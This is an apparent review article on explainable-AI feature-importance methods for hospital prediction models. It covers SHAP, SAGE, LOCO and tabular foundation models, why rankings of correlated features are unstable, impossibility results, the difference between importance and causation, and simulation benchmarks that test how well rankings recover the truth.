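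Averaging can also cancel out differences between groups of patients. Yan, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) show this in *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies*, using a model of falls among 245,614 Scottish patients over 50. They calculated SHAP values separately for a low-risk and a high-risk group, then split the low-risk group at age 65. Antipsychotic drugs and a history of stroke affected the predicted risk in opposite directions in younger and older patients. When they added 221 such interactions to a standard regression model, its concordance index (the counterpart of AUROC for time to an event) rose from 0.805 to 0.811. The hidden differences were therefore real, but including them improved accuracy only slightly.

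The ranking also depends on which patients are included in the average. Lauritsen and colleagues averaged relevance only over patients who developed the condition, which for sepsis means 2.44 percent of admissions. Their ranking shows what the network responds to in patients who became ill and leaves out the false alarms that ward staff would also have to deal with.

Mean absolute SHAP measures how far a feature moves the predictions, whether or not it moves them closer to the truth, so a feature can rank high even if the model has only fitted noise in it. SAGE, a related method that Yasenov and Adams-Cohen used, applies the Shapley formula to the reduction in prediction error instead of the prediction, so such a feature should score about zero or below when SAGE is calculated on new patients.

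### Tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN, are pretrained on millions of synthetic tables before they are applied to a hospital's data. The user supplies a table of past patients with known outcomes, called the context, along with the new patients, and the model predicts outcomes for the new patients without changing its weights. The predictions therefore depend on both the pretrained network and the context, so a feature ranking may change if the hospital uses a different set of past patients.

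The general methods still work. For permutation importance, the analyst shuffles a column among the new patients and leaves the context alone. For LOCO, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen remove the column from both the context and the new patients and run the model again. This avoids the retraining that a boosted-tree model would need, although each run is slow on a large table. SHAP needs many such runs, so attention scores are attractive despite their weaknesses. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) reports that SHAP values and attention maps from TabPFN agreed on a synthetic table with two informative columns and the rest random. This was an easy test because the random columns were unrelated to anything else, whereas the measurements in a patient's record overlap.

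Olsen and Christensen use TabPFN to explain other models. The hard part of a SHAP calculation that accounts for correlation between features is estimating the model's average prediction for patients who share the same values for a given subset of features. For each subset, they give TabPFN only those features and have it predict the explained model's output. Eight features make 254 subsets, since the empty and full sets need no estimate. Fitting a separate neural network for each would take far longer. The number of subsets doubles with every extra feature, so exact calculation is still not possible for a table with 50 columns.

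ExplainerPFN estimates SHAP values without running the model being explained. Fonseca and Stoyanovich generated synthetic tables, trained a small neural network on each, calculated SHAP values for it, and trained ExplainerPFN to predict those values from the features and the network's outputs. A hospital whose vendor keeps its risk model secret could run ExplainerPFN on its own patients' features and risk scores.

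However, the result could not show how the vendor's model uses its inputs. If two columns always contain the same value, a model that uses only one of them and a model that uses only the other make identical predictions, but their SHAP values differ when the calculation ignores correlation. No method that uses only the predictions can tell the two models apart. Fonseca and Stoyanovich accept this and aim for the values that would be most typical across the models in their training data. Those models were all networks with a single hidden layer, but a vendor's model may well consist of boosted trees.

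## What theory shows about the limits of a ranking

Ranking features is difficult even when the vendor discloses the model. Someone who knew exactly how every feature relates to the outcome would still have to choose a definition of importance, and different definitions can produce different rankings.

### Four definitions of importance

For a simulation study, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen set out four definitions of population importance. They start from the predictive value of a set of features, $v(S)$, which is the error of the best constant prediction minus the error of the best prediction that uses only the features in $S$.

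- Structural importance is yes if the best possible prediction depends on the feature, and no if the other features can replace it completely.
- Marginal importance is $v(\{j\})$, the predictive value of the feature alone.
- Conditional importance is the value of all the features minus the value of all except $j$, which is the quantity that LOCO estimates.
- Shapley importance is the average of what $j$ adds over every order in which the features could arrive.

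Their example is an outcome $Y = ZW + \text{noise}$, with a third feature, $Q$, that is correlated with $Z$ but has no effect on the outcome. In a hospital, $Z$ might be how poorly a patient's kidneys work, $W$ the dose of a drug that the kidneys clear, and $Q$ the level of urea in the blood, each measured relative to the average patient. A high dose raises the outcome score for patients with poor kidney function and lowers it for the rest, so neither dose nor kidney function predicts the outcome alone.

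Suppose the correlation between urea and kidney function is 0.8. Kidney function and dose together have a predictive value of 1. Urea accounts for 0.8², or 64 percent, of the variation in kidney function, so urea and dose together have a value of 0.64. All three features together have a value of 1, and every other combination has a value of 0.

| Feature | Structural | Marginal | Conditional | Shapley |
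|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney function ($Z$) | yes | 0 | 0.36 | 0.287 |
| Dose ($W$) | yes | 0 | 1 | 0.607 |
| Urea ($Q$) | no | 0 | 0 | 0.107 |

Kidney function has a conditional importance of 0.36 because urea can replace 0.64 of its contribution. Urea adds 0.64 when the features are added in the order dose, urea, kidney function, and nothing in the other five possible orders, so its Shapley value is 0.64 divided by 6, or 0.107.

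Each column serves a different purpose in a hospital. A team deciding which inputs a new model needs can use structural importance, and could drop urea. Marginal importance helps in the search for a single cheap test, though none of the three inputs would work as one. Conditional importance helps a hospital that already records dose and urea decide whether to pay for a proper kidney function test. Shapley importance suits a summary in which several measurements of the same thing should share the credit.

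Yasenov and Adams-Cohen stress that giving a proxy some of the shared credit "is not an error". That is true of the arithmetic, but a doctor would be wrong to take urea's 0.107 to mean that the urea test adds information beyond the other two.

If the correlation rises to 0.99, kidney function's Shapley importance falls to 0.173 and urea's rises to 0.163. The true order is unchanged, but the gap is so small that a model trained on a few thousand patients could easily reverse the order.

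### The proof that something has to give

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever the first has the higher importance score in the model. A stable ranking is the same for every model the training procedure might produce. A complete ranking orders every pair of features, with no ties.

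Suppose that training can produce one model in which creatinine scores higher than urea and another in which urea scores higher. A complete ranking must place one above the other, say creatinine above urea. If the ranking is stable, it keeps this order for the second model. But a ranking that is faithful to the second model places urea above creatinine, so a complete ranking cannot be both stable and faithful.

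The proof assumes only that training can produce both models, which Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property. They show that this holds when two features play exactly the same role in the data. Swapping the two columns in any model that relies mainly on creatinine gives an equally accurate model that relies mainly on urea. A training procedure with some randomness and no built-in preference for either feature will sometimes produce one model and sometimes the other. Caraker and colleagues also checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

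Real features are rarely interchangeable, and a single model among thousands that reverses the order of two features is enough to make their ranking unstable by the theorem's definition. The theorem therefore matters in practice only if the order changes often. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 boosted-tree models, with different random seeds, on a public breast cancer dataset that has 30 measurements of cells from 569 tumor samples. In 180 of the 435 pairs of features (41 percent), the features swapped places in the TreeSHAP ranking more than 10 percent of the time. The largest perimeter and the largest area, which have a correlation of 0.98, swapped 48 percent of the time.

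Part of that instability arose because each seed also changed which test patients the SHAP values covered. In one comparison, fixing the test patients reduced the share of unstable pairs from 37 percent to 23 percent. Correlation alone is also not enough to make a pair's ranking unstable. Mean area and the mean number of concave points have a correlation of 0.82 but swapped places only 2 percent of the time, because one is clearly more important than the other.

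Caraker and colleagues then surveyed 77 public datasets, training 20 models on each, and found at least one unstable pair of correlated features in 52 of them (68 percent). Because one pair is enough for a dataset to count, the rate was higher for larger tables, at 93 percent compared with 35 percent for tables with fewer than 20 features. They also report instability in six of nine "healthcare-related" datasets, but that group includes one on software defects and one on how chemicals break down in the environment, so it is weak evidence about hospitals.

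Removing all randomness from training keeps a ranking stable only while the training data stay the same. Without random sampling of rows or columns, XGBoost produced the same model every time. But when Caraker and colleagues trained each of 50 such models on a different 80 percent of the patients, 45 of the 435 feature pairs became unstable again. A hospital that updates its model every year with new patients changes its training data in a similar way.

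### Why boosting favors whichever feature came first

Boosted trees can amplify one feature's small, accidental advantage over another because each new tree fits the errors left by the earlier ones. Suppose creatinine and urea carry nearly the same information and the first tree happens to split on creatinine. That split removes much of what the two features share, so both become less useful to the next tree. The remaining errors tend to favor creatinine slightly, so the next split is also more likely to use it. After hundreds of trees, creatinine can have most of the importance even though urea would have worked equally well.

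Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, tested this idea on simulated data with 50 features in ten correlated groups of five. They measured stability as the average rank correlation between repeated runs, where 1 means an identical order. With a correlation of 0.9 inside each group, a single tuned model scored 0.958. One very large model, with about 15,000 trees trained in sequence, scored 0.938, the lowest of the nine methods they compared. Spreading a similar number of trees over independently trained models and averaging the SHAP values raised the score to 0.977.

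These differences are small, but on the breast cancer data the same comparison gave 0.376 for a single tuned model and 0.925 for the average. Caraker and colleagues also report that averaged rankings are more accurate in simulations. They acknowledge that the simulations favor averaging, because they defined the true importance as an equal share for every feature in a group, and averaging is designed to produce equal shares.

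The impossibility paper derives a formula for how much boosting favors the feature it splits on first. With correlation $\rho$, that feature should have $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the importance of the features correlated with it, or about 5 times at a correlation of 0.9. The measured ratio, based on how often the trees used each feature, was 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees of depth 3, so the bias is real but much milder than the formula predicts. Random forests mostly avoid it because their trees don't depend on one another.

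### Averaging models and reporting ties

The order of two features can depend on the training run, so Caraker and colleagues recommend training about 25 models and averaging each feature's mean absolute SHAP value across them. For each pair of features, they divide the average difference by its standard error. If the result is below 1.96, they rank the two features as tied. The hospital's prediction model stays the same.

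The number of models needed depends on how close the two features are:

$$M_{\min}=\left\lceil 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\right\rceil$$

Here $\Delta$ is the average difference in importance between the two features, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference across models. With the number of models the formula gives, the averaged order is wrong about 5 percent of the time. For the largest perimeter and the largest area, $\Delta$ is about 0.15 times $\sigma$, so the formula gives about 120 models. With 25 models, the two features still swapped order 30 percent of the time. With 50 they never did, but the experiment had only 50 models, so every average of 50 was presumably the same.

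An averaged ranking is incomplete, because some pairs of features tie, and somewhat less faithful to the model in use, because it describes what the training procedure tends to produce. If a model flags a patient mainly because of creatinine, but creatinine and urea tie in the average, the average explains that alert poorly. Caraker and colleagues accept this and suggest reporting a model's own SHAP values, with a warning about the unstable pairs, when explaining that specific model. The average is the better guide for a researcher who wants to know which measurements predict death from sepsis.

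A related option is to report a group of features as one item. Caraker and colleagues suggest giving the correlated group's total, which is stable, and stating that the order within the group is not. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) makes a similar recommendation based on a different theorem, which shows that one score per feature cannot represent even some very simple functions when the features include a single correlated group. Scores for groups of features can represent those functions. A doctor may lose little when a chart shows "kidney markers" as one bar, since high creatinine and high urea usually prompt the same examination.

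### Different rankings from one fixed model

Explanations can also disagree without retraining. The sampling versions of SHAP choose background patients at random, so a second run on the same patient and model can give a different list. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls this explanation multiplicity and measures it on three financial datasets and one diabetes dataset. The researchers ran KernelSHAP five times on each fixed model, with 100 background rows each time, and compared every pair of runs.

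In the worst reported case, a transformer that predicts credit problems for 9,000 test applicants, the top-ranked feature differed in 42.9 percent of the comparisons between two runs. Choosing the background rows more carefully reduced this to 32.0 percent. On the diabetes data, which has only 392 patients, the usual top feature stayed on top in about 96 to 97 percent of runs, and retraining the model generally caused more disagreement than rerunning the explanation.

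The usual check of stability, which measures the distance between two sets of SHAP values, would have missed these changes in ranking. When Hwang and colleagues measured that distance, almost none of the differences exceeded their reference for random variation. The values had barely moved, but many were so close together that a tiny change reversed their order. On the credit data, several types of model had less consistent explanations for confident predictions, where an applicant's predicted risk was very high or very low, than for predictions near 50 percent.

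Replacing the random background with a few dozen or a hundred representative averages made the runs agree much better, but the resulting top three features often differed from those that Hwang and colleagues obtained with the full training data as background. With a different background, the method reliably calculates a slightly different quantity. TreeSHAP with the tree's own proportions uses no random background, so it gives the same answer every time for a fixed model, but its answers can still change when the model is retrained.

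### Earlier impossibility results

A ranking can also be perfectly reproducible and still mislead readers who want to know something it does not measure. Readers often want to know what would happen to the prediction if one value changed a little. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can be no better than random guessing at answering this question.

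Their theorem covers any method with two properties. The contributions must add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, and when a model is a sum of separate one-feature functions, each feature's contribution must depend only on its own function. An example with one feature shows why such methods fail. Suppose two models that use only lactate give a patient with a lactate of 2 a risk of 20 percent, and both have an average risk of 10 percent among the background patients. Lactate's contribution is +10 points in each, even if the risk at a lactate of 2 is still rising in one model and has already peaked and is falling in the other. The contribution is the same because it compares the patient with the background and doesn't depend on the slope at the patient's own value.

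Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any contribution and any local behavior when the class of models is flexible enough. Neural networks are flexible enough, but linear models are not. Boosted trees don't meet the exact conditions because their predictions change in steps, but the lactate example also applies to them.

Worst cases may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a simple family of one-variable formulas, the sign of the contribution did not match the direction of the slope between 25 and 50 percent of the time. They also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, moved one feature at a time up and down by up to 10 percent of its range, and checked whether SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted the change. Both performed close to random guessing. On simple tabular data, the plain gradient could do better.

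Medical researchers have drawn this kind of conclusion. In one study of clinical trials, cited by Bilodeau and colleagues, researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. That does not follow in general. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest testing the model directly instead. To learn how the score responds to lactate, a hospital can change the value from 2 to 3, keep every other input the same and look at the new risk.

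*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) raises a different objection, that Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature first. The paper calls a set of features sufficient if fixing them at the patient's values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient, and a feature is irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal sufficient set. In the paper's example, a small decision tree uses four yes-or-no features and predicts 0 for someone whose four values are all 0. Features 2, 3 and 4 are sufficient for that prediction, and feature 1 is irrelevant. Yet feature 1 has a Shapley value of 0.172, while the other three have −0.120 each, so a ranking by absolute value would put feature 1 first.

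This happens because Shapley values also count a feature's effect when few other features are known. The tree's average output over all 16 possible combinations is 3/16. Knowing only that feature 1 is 0 doubles the average to 3/8, and feature 1's Shapley value reflects this increase even though the feature changes nothing once the other three are known. Urea's value of 0.107 arose in the same way.

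Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7 percent of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one combination of values. That figure overstates how often a reader would meet the problem, because a function is included even if only one of its 16 combinations is affected. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in at most about 10 percent of individual combinations, and ranked first in fewer than 2 in 1,000. Their paper *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the proof to functions with any number of yes-or-no features. Another of their papers, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), shows that a relevant feature can also get a Shapley value of exactly zero.

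The reply to these results is that SHAP does what its definition requires. Caraker and colleagues write that their own theorem is no criticism of SHAP, which "correctly computes Shapley values for each model". Yasenov and Adams-Cohen defend giving credit to proxies on the same grounds. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this reply. They think the definition is wrong for explanations because it averages over sets of features that should not count. They also report that the SHAP software's output had little or no correlation with the exact Shapley values in their experiments, so the software may not even follow the definition.

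The dispute is partly about words. Exact Shapley values undisputedly satisfy their four conditions, but nobody has shown that those conditions match what a doctor wants to know. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) had already made this point, arguing that the game behind the calculation fits its proposed uses only in narrow settings with a clear interpretation. Checking what a piece of software responds to, against a stated background, is probably one such setting, but choosing a treatment is not.

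### Why importance is not cause

Suppose 1,000 patients have a serious infection and 100 of them are in shock. Doctors give noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, to all 100 and to nobody else. Of the treated patients, 40 die, but 60 would have died without the drug. Of the other 900 patients, 45 die.

A model that includes the drug but no measure of shock would predict a risk of 40 percent for treated patients and 5 percent for the rest. The average risk is 8.5 percent, so the drug's SHAP value for a treated patient is +31.5 points, even though the drug lowers that patient's risk by 20 points. The model is accurate and the SHAP value is correct, but a doctor who stopped the drug because it ranked highest would cause deaths.

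Adding shock to the model would not solve the problem. Every patient in shock got the drug and nobody else did, so the two columns are identical and the records contain no untreated patient in shock for comparison. Shock, the drug or both might rank as important, depending on the model and the method.

Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, simulated 20,000 hospital patients with known causes of kidney disease to show how ordinary such errors are. They trained an XGBoost model on smoking, high blood pressure, age and insulin prescriptions. On 100,000 new patients, the model was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.80. Insulin came first in the SHAP ranking even though it had no effect on kidney disease in the simulation, because diabetes caused both the disease and the prescriptions and was not among the model's inputs.

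The results for smoking and age were also misleading. Smoking ranked last, although it was a true cause, because it acted by raising blood pressure, which the model already included. Older age appeared to lower the risk, although it raised it in the simulation, because the data covered only people in hospital. Older people are often admitted for other reasons, so a younger patient is more likely to have kidney disease.

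The age result also complicates the common argument that doctors can use explanations to judge whether a model makes sense. A doctor who saw that older age lowered the predicted risk might reasonably reject the model, even though the pattern was correct for hospital patients. Carriero and colleagues note that age could be worth keeping if the model will be used on similar patients. A surprising direction can reflect a dangerous shortcut, as with asthma in the Pittsburgh pneumonia data, or a real feature of the patients in the data, and doctors can't tell which from the ranking alone.

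Simple models have the same limitation. Epidemiologists use the term "Table 2 fallacy" for reading every coefficient in a regression as a causal effect, when the assumptions this requires usually hold for at most one of them. To learn whether changing a treatment would help, a hospital needs a randomized trial or an observational study designed around that treatment.

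## How well the rankings recover the truth in simulated data

Carriero and colleagues wrote the rules that generated the data for their 20,000 simulated patients, so they knew that insulin did not cause kidney disease in them. Real hospital records have no such known rules, so researchers cannot check a ranking made from them against the truth. Instead, they often check whether several methods agree or whether experts find the ranking plausible. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, calls these checks circular, because a mistake shared by the methods or the experts would pass.

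Simulation also lets researchers calculate exact Shapley values that respect the correlations between features, because they choose the distribution of the data. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) explains that researchers using real data would need enough patients with each combination of features, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features.

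### Building and scoring a simulated table

In their November 2026 study, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen draw the features from a normal distribution and give each one a role. Signal features enter the formula for the outcome. Each redundant feature is paired with a signal, and the formula uses the average of the two, as if two devices had measured the same blood pressure. A proxy is correlated with a signal but does not enter the formula, like urea in the earlier kidney example. Null features are unrelated to the outcome and to all other features. A table with 10 features has 2 signals, 1 redundant feature, 1 proxy and 6 nulls, and a table with 50 has five times as many of each.

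The outcome comes from one of four formulas. The linear formula adds up the signals, and the threshold formula does the same but ignores values below average. The nonlinear formula mixes straight lines, squares, waves and absolute values. The interaction formula multiplies signals in pairs, so no feature predicts anything alone. Random noise accounts for a fifth of the outcome's variation, so a perfect model would explain 80 percent of it.

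Each table has 200 or 1,000 rows, 10 or 50 features, and a correlation of 0, 0.5 or 0.9 within each pair. Combined with four formulas, these settings give 48 scenarios, and the study generated 50 new tables for each. It compared two tabular foundation models (TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2), three boosted-tree programs (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) and an elastic net, which is a linear regression that shrinks weak weights towards zero.

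Yasenov and Adams-Cohen ran the same importance calculations on every model. They fitted the model to one feature at a time for marginal importance, and used LOCO for conditional importance and SAGE for Shapley importance. They also checked whether the top features in each ranking were the ones in the formula, which is the structural definition of importance. They used three scores to compare the estimates with the truth.

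The F1 score measures whether the right features are at the top of the ranking. If $k$ features have a true importance above zero, the test compares them with the top $k$ features in the estimated ranking. Because the two lists have the same length, F1 is the share of the selected features that are correct, so three right out of four gives 0.75. Random picks would score 0.3 to 0.4 in most scenarios. The test uses the true $k$, which a hospital team would not know.

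Spearman correlation measures whether the order is right:

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

Here $d_j$ is the difference between feature $j$'s true and estimated rank, and $m$ is the number of features ranked. The formula holds when no features tie. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen leave out the nulls, because otherwise a method would get most of the credit just for ranking them last. In a 10-feature table, this leaves four features, so swapping two adjacent ones lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8.

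Ties in true importance lower the highest score a method can reach, because a redundant feature and its partner have the same true importance but almost never get the same estimate. In a table with four ranked features and one such pair, an otherwise perfect ranking scores about 0.95. In the linear scenarios, where many features tie, an otherwise perfect ranking by conditional importance would average about 0.93.

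The third score is the error in size. The test converts true and estimated importances into shares of their totals, $\tilde\psi_j$ and $\tilde\phi_j$, and takes the root of the average squared difference over the $p$ features:

$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{p}\sum_j(\tilde\phi_j-\tilde\psi_j)^2}$$

If three features have true shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent and a method estimates 60, 20 and 20, the root-mean-square error is about 0.08. The average share gets smaller as features are added, so errors from 10-feature and 50-feature tables are not comparable.

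### Foundation models against boosted trees

The table shows average results for the nonlinear formula. The Shapley rows cover only 10-feature tables, because SAGE took too long on 50.

| Importance | Score | TabPFN-3 | TabICLv2 | Three boosted-tree programs | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | F1 | 0.942 | 0.912 | 0.774 to 0.845 | 0.549 |
| Marginal | Spearman | 0.921 | 0.911 | 0.809 to 0.868 | −0.028 |
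| Conditional | F1 | 0.896 | 0.912 | 0.903 to 0.908 | 0.517 |
| Conditional | Spearman | 0.809 | 0.823 | 0.743 to 0.779 | 0.210 |
| Shapley | F1 | 0.914 | 0.906 | 0.896 to 0.906 | 0.485 |
| Shapley | Spearman | 0.803 | 0.812 | 0.788 to 0.816 | −0.039 |

The foundation models have a clear lead on marginal importance. Their error in size is also much lower, at 0.014 and 0.019 against 0.053 to 0.098 for the trees. But the way the trees were refitted probably explains part of this lead. For each boosted-tree program, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen took the best of ten combinations of settings, including the number of trees, and reused it for every refit. A model with hundreds of trees and only one column to split on starts to fit the noise, and its predictions for new rows can become worse than predicting the average.

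This effect can be large. Under the interaction formula, every feature's true marginal importance is zero, so the absolute values of the estimates should sum to about zero. They summed to 0.07 times the outcome's variance for TabPFN-3 and 0.32 times for TabICLv2, but to between 1.7 and 6.5 times for the boosted trees. The foundation models avoid the problem because they have no settings to tune for each table. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen acknowledge that retuning the trees for each refit could shrink the gap, but they did not test this.

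The results for the other definitions fit that explanation. With LOCO, which removes only one feature and so hardly changes the best settings, the foundation models lead by less. With SAGE, which does not refit the model, the two kinds of model perform about equally well. Most of the differences in the Shapley rows are smaller than the random error remaining after 50 repetitions, typically about 0.03 for the Spearman correlation.

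The foundation models and the trees also scored close to each other on structural importance. Their top features by LOCO had an average F1 of 0.94 to 0.99 with the linear and threshold formulas and 0.79 to 0.83 with interactions. The elastic net did well on the simpler formulas but scored 0.365 on interactions, where picking features at random would average about 0.35.

The foundation models did worse than the trees in one scenario that resembles hospital records more than most of the others do. It has interactions, 50 features, 1,000 rows and a correlation of 0.9 within pairs of features. The F1 for conditional importance was about 0.67 for TabPFN-3 and 0.57 for TabICLv2, compared with an average of 0.75 for the trees. Of the 15 features that mattered, TabICLv2 therefore missed six or seven and the trees missed about four.

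Better predictions did not always come with better rankings. When the simulated data included interactions, the foundation models' avoidable prediction error was 0.22 and 0.27 times the outcome's variance, compared with 0.40 to 0.55 for the tree models. Yet two of the tree models, LightGBM and CatBoost, found the features with Shapley importance nearly as well as the foundation models did.

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen left out TreeSHAP, gain and Gini importance because they work only for trees, so the study did not test the rankings that most clinical papers report. SAGE needs the distribution of the unknown features given the known ones, and the researchers supplied the exact distribution from which they had drawn the data. This gave SAGE an advantage, because a hospital would have to estimate that distribution.

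*Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (2020) tested average SHAP values on simulated tables with 200 features, most of them irrelevant, and between 500 and 4,000 rows. The mean absolute SHAP value tracked true population importance less closely than an estimator designed for that purpose did. This is expected, since that average doesn't account for predictive accuracy.

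### Explanations for one case at a time

A doctor at the bedside usually sees a local explanation, and a good global ranking does not guarantee a good local one. Katakam tested local explanations of neural networks on three simulated tasks, each with 5,000 rows, three classes and 20 features, of which only the first five or six carried information.

Katakam also proposed the method that did best. AGOP-IxG starts from the gradient $g$ of the predicted class's score. During preparation, it calculates this gradient for all $n$ training rows and combines them into a matrix:

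$$M=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i g_i^{\top}$$

The matrix records which features the network responds to and which of those responses go together. The method keeps only the main patterns, as a simplified matrix $M_K$, and scores feature $j$ for a new case as

$$e_j=(x_j-x'_j)\,(g M_K)_j$$

where $x'_j$ is the feature's average. Suppose a network responds strongly to lactate in most patients and to room number only by accident. For one patient, the gradients are 0.5 for lactate and 0.3 for room number. If $M_K$ multiplies the first by 1 and the second by 0.04, the results are 0.5 and 0.012, so room number almost disappears from the chart. The same filter could also hide a feature that matters a great deal to a few unusual patients.

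The table compares AGOP-IxG with Integrated Gradients, a version of SHAP for neural networks, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's predictions for slightly altered copies of the case. The noise share is the fraction of importance that a method assigned to irrelevant features.

| Method | Linear: Spearman | Linear: noise share | Nonlinear: Spearman | Nonlinear: noise share | Interaction: Spearman | Interaction: noise share |
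|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.066 | 0.516 | 0.244 | 0.534 | 0.402 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.160 | 0.511 | 0.409 | 0.466 | 0.496 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.172 | 0.358 | 0.619 | 0.230 | 0.629 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 0.245 | 0.403 | 0.453 | 0.432 | 0.526 |

Ties also lower these correlations. In the linear task, 15 of the 20 features have a true importance of zero, so even an explanation that ranked the other five first and in the correct order would reach only about 0.76. The share of importance given to features unrelated to the outcome is easier to interpret. With interactions, that share was 40 percent for the best method and half for SHAP. AGOP-IxG was at least 350 times faster than SHAP, which took about 33 seconds for 1,000 cases.

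At least 14 of the 20 features are pure noise, so the test suits AGOP-IxG, which filters out noise. Katakam also scored only the cases that the network classified correctly, because a network may use other features when it gets a case wrong. This excluded 8 percent of the linear cases and about 15 percent of the others. A doctor would most need a good explanation in the excluded cases, and they would be hard to spot from the network's confidence, which averaged about 94 percent when it was wrong and 99 percent when it was right.

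AGOP-IxG no longer led on real data. Katakam replaced each method's top-ranked features with their averages, retrained the network and measured how quickly accuracy fell, on one table of incomes and another of credit card defaults. The five methods performed almost equally, with AGOP-IxG last on incomes and third on defaults. The experiment tested global rankings, which AGOP-IxG was not designed for, and neither table was medical.

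### Earlier neural networks that rank features

Neural networks can also produce a ranking while they learn to predict. Uçar and Hajiramezanali (2022) described one such method, XTab, in *Parameter Averaging for Feature Ranking*. It trains a small network several times from different starting weights and averages the trained weights. Their main test had 10 uncorrelated features. The sixth determined the outcome in 45 percent of rows, the first in 35 percent and the second in 20 percent, so they treated sixth, first, second as the correct order.

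XTab found this order in all ten runs. TabNet, a network that selects a few features at each step, found it in only four, although its reported accuracy was above 99 percent every time. Permutation importance, applied to a random forest or a boosted-tree model, also gave the right order, so XTab mainly solved a problem specific to neural networks. Uçar and Hajiramezanali acknowledge that overlapping features in real data make ranking harder, and suggest using XTab there to select features instead of ranking them.

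sTabNet uses attention weights. Raieli, Jeanray and colleagues (2024), in *A Neural Network Alternative to Tree-based Models*, tested it on simulated tables with 1,000 rows and 100 features, of which 10 were informative. The attention weights separated those ten from the noise better than XGBoost's own scores or SHAP values for XGBoost did, especially when the classes were hard to tell apart. However, the test compared the average weight of the two groups and did not check the order of the ten. On gene data from breast cancer patients, Raieli and colleagues had no true ranking, so they checked whether the top 100 genes were known cancer genes. That is the plausibility check that Katakam criticizes.

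A third method, Iterative Feature Exclusion, hides one feature at a time, calculates attention scores for the rest and averages the results. Shaninah, Baraka and Mohd Noor (2024), in *Iterative Feature Exclusion Ranking for Deep Tabular Learning*, tested it on four public tables, including customer records from a telephone company and the Titanic passenger list. They had no true ranking either, so they used the ranking from GradientSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, as "ground truth". Their method's ranking agreed with GradientSHAP's more closely than XGBoost's did, and they concluded that their method ranks features better "according to their true importance".

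That conclusion is circular. If creatinine matters more than urea but GradientSHAP puts urea first, a method that makes the same mistake scores higher than one that correctly puts creatinine first. XGBoost may also rely on different features than the network does, so faithful rankings for the two models could differ. The experiment measured agreement with GradientSHAP, which doesn't show which ranking was better.

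Comparing SHAP rankings is more defensible when the aim is to measure how similar two datasets are. *A Multifaceted Benchmarking of Synthetic Electronic Health Record Generation Models* (2022) trained models on real hospital records and on artificial copies, then counted how many of the top 20 or 25 SHAP features the models shared. This overlap is one test of whether the copies resemble the originals, even if SHAP misjudges both sets of models in the same way.

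### When the model has not learned the formula

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, object to using the formula behind simulated data as the truth, because a model trained on the data may not have learned the formula. Suppose the formula contains creatinine but not urea, and a network trained on 1,000 rows relies on both because they are correlated. An explanation that gives urea some importance describes the network accurately but loses points in the test. A low score could therefore come from a bad explanation or from a good explanation of an imperfect model.

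Even a perfect network may not match the reference. In Katakam's linear task, the class with the highest score wins, and the reference uses only that class's weights. If higher lactate raised all three class scores equally, it would never change which class won, so a perfect network could ignore lactate even though the reference would list it as important.

Lee and colleagues built networks by hand so that they knew exactly what each one did. One test imitates a patient who has a normal temperature after taking a fever drug. A normal temperature would usually lower the predicted risk, but the drug should cancel that effect. On the handmade network, Integrated Gradients gave neither feature any importance in this case, because the gradient was zero. Its error, the average squared difference from the correct values, was 0.175. Two methods that both estimate Shapley values had errors of 0.470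 (KernelSHAP) and 0.055 (sampling random orders of the features).

On the test of interactions, Integrated Gradients had an error of 0 on the handmade network and 0.084 on a network that Lee and colleagues trained for the same task. The extra error probably comes from the trained network's departures from the formula, since the explanation method was the same. Handmade networks also help to find software faults. DeepLIFT, another explanation method, did badly on a test where it should have been perfect, and Lee and colleagues traced the failure to a mistake in a widely used software library. They accept, though, that results on their tiny, artificial networks may not carry over to real models.

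Other studies explain the function that generated the data. *VARSHAP* (2025) simulates three groups of patients and applies each explanation method both to trained neural networks and directly to this function, which removes the model's error. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) changes the inputs to a known function and derives the importance of each feature from the response. It argues that many earlier benchmarks had only one true ranking for the whole dataset, so they cannot be used to judge explanations of single cases.

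The objection has less force against Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, who want to know how much each feature helps to predict the outcome in the population. For that purpose, a model's failure to learn the formula is a genuine error. They split the total error into two parts:

$$\psi-\hat\phi=(\psi-\phi)+(\phi-\hat\phi)$$

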